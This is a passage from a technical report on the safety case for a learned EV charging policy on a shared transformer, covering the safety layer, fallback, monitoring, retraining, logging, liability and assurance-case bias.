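The 44 kW figure is the highest planned total plus the errors that the system has to tolerate. The headroom projection, with its 5% margin, limits the planned total to 39.9 kW. If the meter reads up to 0.5 kW too low, the chargers deliver up to 0.6 kW more than commanded, and the homes add up to 3 kW in a quarter-hour, the total can reach 44 kW. The fuse would carry that indefinitely, and a 5% overload for a few minutes hardly ages the insulation. The network company still has to accept the figure. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing such criteria on an existing system,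 on standards, or on the judgement of people who know the setting. An existing system would be a lenient benchmark here, since round-robin reached 61 kW.

Four smaller claims support the main one:

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Load measurement | The household reading is at most 0.5 kW too low, and the server knows how old it is | Calibration record, a month's comparison with a second meter, a test that cuts the data link |
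| Safety layer | Whatever the policy requests, the commands fit within 39.9 kW minus the assumed household load | Proof of the formula, code tests with extreme and impossible requests, current measured on each charger model |
| Fallback | When commands stop, at most two ports charge, at 6 amps each | Disconnection and restart tests on each charger model, records of clock errors, copies of the stored schedules |
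| Learned policy | It can only propose how to use the headroom, and cannot change the limit, the margin or the stored schedules | Review of the software's access rights, a test that missing or impossible outputs bring in round-robin |

Writing the safety case exposes a flaw in the earlier design, where each command stays valid for half an hour. If the connection fails just after a command, the homes' demand could rise by 6 kW before the command expires, bringing the total to 47 kW. Renewing commands every five minutes and letting them expire after 15 minutes fixes this. The stored schedule takes over when a command expires, and even if the homes draw 33 kW, two ports charging at the minimum rate bring the total to only 41.3 kW.

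### Why the simple parts can carry most of the burden

None of the first three claims in the table depends on the neural network. If the policy fails completely and requests 220 kW while the homes use 28 kW, the projection still allows only 11.9 kW. Hawkins and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning and note that redundancy from parts that aren't machine-learned may reduce what must be shown about the learned part. Evidence for the projection is also much easier to produce. Its formula can be proved in a few lines, while testing the policy alone would take about 11,000 days without an overload to support a rate of one overload in ten years.

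An operator would be safer claiming no credit for the policy and making the other parts good enough without it, because the policy and the projection can fail from the same cause. If the projection failed on one day in 1,000, and the policy alone would overload the transformer on 0.6% of days, as in simulation, multiplying the two rates would give one overload in about 450 years, assuming the failures are independent. But a household reading that is 20% too low misleads the projection and also raised the policy's overload rate to 4.4% of days in simulation, which shortens the interval to about 60 years.

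The operator still needs evidence that the policy serves drivers well. This division of labour works only where a simple formula can enforce the limit. A claim about voltage at the end of the street would need an accurate network model. If a learned model adjusts the safety layer, as in HetGPS, that model becomes part of the safety argument.

### The operating range

Hawkins and colleagues require the system to monitor the assumptions behind its safety case and to respond when one fails. Their example is a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector is approved only for daylight. The car returns control to the driver when the light fades. A charging site has nobody to take over, so each response has to be automatic or agreed beforehand. The ranges below are illustrative.

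| Condition | Stated range | Response outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | −10 to 35 °C | In hotter weather, use a lower transformer limit set by the network company. In colder weather, double the margin, because the load records include no such evenings |
| Household load | Up to 33 kW | Keep the projection running and store a stricter offline schedule, with one port at a time or none |
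| Rise in household load | Up to 3 kW in 15 minutes | Increase the margin |
| Cars at the site | 20 ports, up to 21 sessions a day | Switch to round-robin behind the projection until the vendor has retrained the policy |
| Cars at nearby homes | No home chargers on this transformer | Recalculate the case before a charger is connected |

One neighbour's car can invalidate the safety case. If a 7 kW home charger starts while the other homes add their usual 3 kW and the connection is down, the total could reach 51 kW. To stay within 44 kW, the operator would have to raise the margin from 5% to about 22%. At the average evening peak, that would cut the power available to the public chargers from 16.9 to 9.8 kW.

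### Monitoring and the staff it needs

To detect changes too gradual to trip a limit, the operator can compare each week's arrival times, energy per car and household peaks with the training data, and count how often the projection reduces the policy's requests.

Suppose the projection acted on 2% of days in shadow mode. An alarm that goes off when the projection acts on three or more days out of 28 would give a false alarm in about 1.8% of four-week periods, or roughly once every four years. If the true rate rose to 15% of days, the alarm would have an 81% chance of going off within four weeks. A count of zero may mean that the projection has stopped working, so the operator could check each month that it still acts on a deliberately excessive request.

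The response should depend on which part of the safety case is in doubt. If the projection acts too often, the server can replace the policy with round-robin behind the same projection. Round-robin needs the projection even more often, but its behaviour is predictable and the case doesn't rely on the policy. If the measured total exceeds 44 kW, the main claim is false, and the fault must be in the meter, the projection, the chargers or the stated range. Replacing the policy wouldn't fix any of these, so the site should switch to its stored schedule until engineers find the cause.

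In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) list five things PJM needs to keep AI in use: skilled staff, a clear purpose with realistic expectations, good data, continuing "care and feeding" of models, and security and risk management. As an example of conditions no longer matching a model's training data, they cite the spring of 2020, when pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak load by 10.4% on average. They warn that when a model's accuracy declines gradually, it is hard to tell when to switch to a backup or retrain.

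Two of PJM's own projects failed for lack of upkeep. One, a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids, tested well, but PJM dropped it because nobody was assigned to maintain it. The other flagged unusual bids in one of PJM's markets. Its dashboards broke when the market data changed, volunteers weren't always available to watch them, and there was no procedure for handling an unusual bid.

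A charging company with 1,000 sites and the alarm described above would get about 18 false alarms every four weeks, or nearly one per working day. Without staff to investigate them, the company would probably start ignoring real alarms too.

### Retraining and rollback

Hawkins and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every update as well as to the first installation. In practice, the vendor gives each retrained network a new version number and keeps its weights, training data, simulator version and reward formula. The new version then goes through the same simulated stress tests, a period in shadow mode and a staged release. The evidence for the meter, the projection and the stored schedules remains valid because none of it depends on the weights, which makes frequent retraining practical.

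A fixed set of tests loses value with repeated use. If an inadequate policy has a 5% chance of passing and the vendor submits ten inadequate candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Keeping the tests from the developers, as in the vehicle example, and drawing new test evenings for each submission reduces this risk.

Rolling back to the previous version requires its weights and software that still supplies inputs in the old format. Rollback works well against a faulty update but is less useful against drift, because the previous version learned from even older habits. Round-robin behind the projection is the better choice for drift.

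### Logs

Journalists and regulators have begun to ask whether utilities can explain what their AI did. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement about utilities' AI in general. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that the New York regulator, as part of its inquiry, ordered utilities to file an inventory of their AI uses and disclose the procedures that govern them, because the extent of AI in their operations was unclear.

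A charging policy's decisions should be easier to reconstruct than those of most AI systems, because its inputs are a short list of numbers. For each decision, the log needs to include the inputs and their age, the policy version, the power requested, the assumed limit and household load, the commands sent, and the current each charger delivered. This comes to about 200 numbers every five minutes, or less than 100 MB a year. An engineer can then rerun the network with the stored weights and check that it produces the same request. Imrie and colleagues recommend logging sequences of states, because an RL policy's mistake may develop over many steps. For example, a backlog at 6 p.m. may result from decisions made at 3 p.m.

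Suppose the transformer reached 47 kW one evening. The log shows that the policy requested 20 kW, the household reading was 28 kW and three minutes old, and the projection allowed 11.9 kW. The chargers delivered 11.9 kW, so the homes must have used 35.1 kW. Either the meter was wrong or a large new load had just started, and neither the policy nor the projection caused the overload.

### Who answers for an overload

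The vendor, the charge point operator and the network company each control different parts of the safety case. The operator is the natural owner of the whole case because it sends the commands and can switch the policy off. But it depends on the network company for the transformer's limit, the household reading and notice of new loads, and on the vendor for test results and warning of updates. Contracts and national law decide who pays for damage. The table shows one way to divide responsibility that the parties could write into their contracts.

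| What the log shows | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The household reading was too low | The network company, if it supplies the reading |
| A new home charger started on the transformer, and nobody had told the operator | The network company, if it knew about the charger |
| The commands exceeded the headroom | The charge point operator, even if a vendor's update disabled the projection |
| The commands were right, but a charger delivered more | The charge point operator, which can then claim against the manufacturer |
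| The policy requested too much and the projection reduced it | No overload occurred, but the vendor answers to the operator if drivers got poor service |

Charging contracts could copy the way data centres agree to reduce their consumption. The software company Emerald AI passes utilities' requests for reductions to data centres. Its head of product told Utility Dive that utilities keep the authority to call for reductions, and that both sides agree in advance on the largest reduction, the minimum notice, and how often and how long events may last. The data centre sets minimum levels that protect its critical work. In a charging contract, the equivalent could be the 6-amp minimum or a guaranteed amount of energy. But the homes on the 42 kW transformer would also lose power if the fuse blew, and they have no contract with the vendor or the charge point operator.

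### The objection about confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case are usually trying to get a system approved, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that unstated assumptions can create false confidence.

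The usual reply is to make the search for objections part of the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for safety case authors to look systematically for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument, and record how they resolved each one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that suggest a claim is false, such as a recorded load of 47 kW, from those that weaken the support for it, such as a meter moved after calibration. *Assurance 2.0* also proposes writing a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. It describes outside reviewers as a good defence, but notes that they tend to become involved late and only occasionally.

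These measures help only if someone thinks of the right objection, and the operator still chooses and pays the reviewers. The countercase is probably the most useful of them for a charging site, because its author must describe a specific overload. On the 42 kW site, that author would start with the meter. If it begins to read 20% too low after its month of comparison, the projection will use 26.4 kW for the homes' load when they are drawing 33 kW, and will allow 13.5 kW of charging. The transformer will then carry 46.5 kW for as long as the fault lasts, even though every other component is working as designed. To answer this objection, the operator would have to keep the second meter in place permanently.
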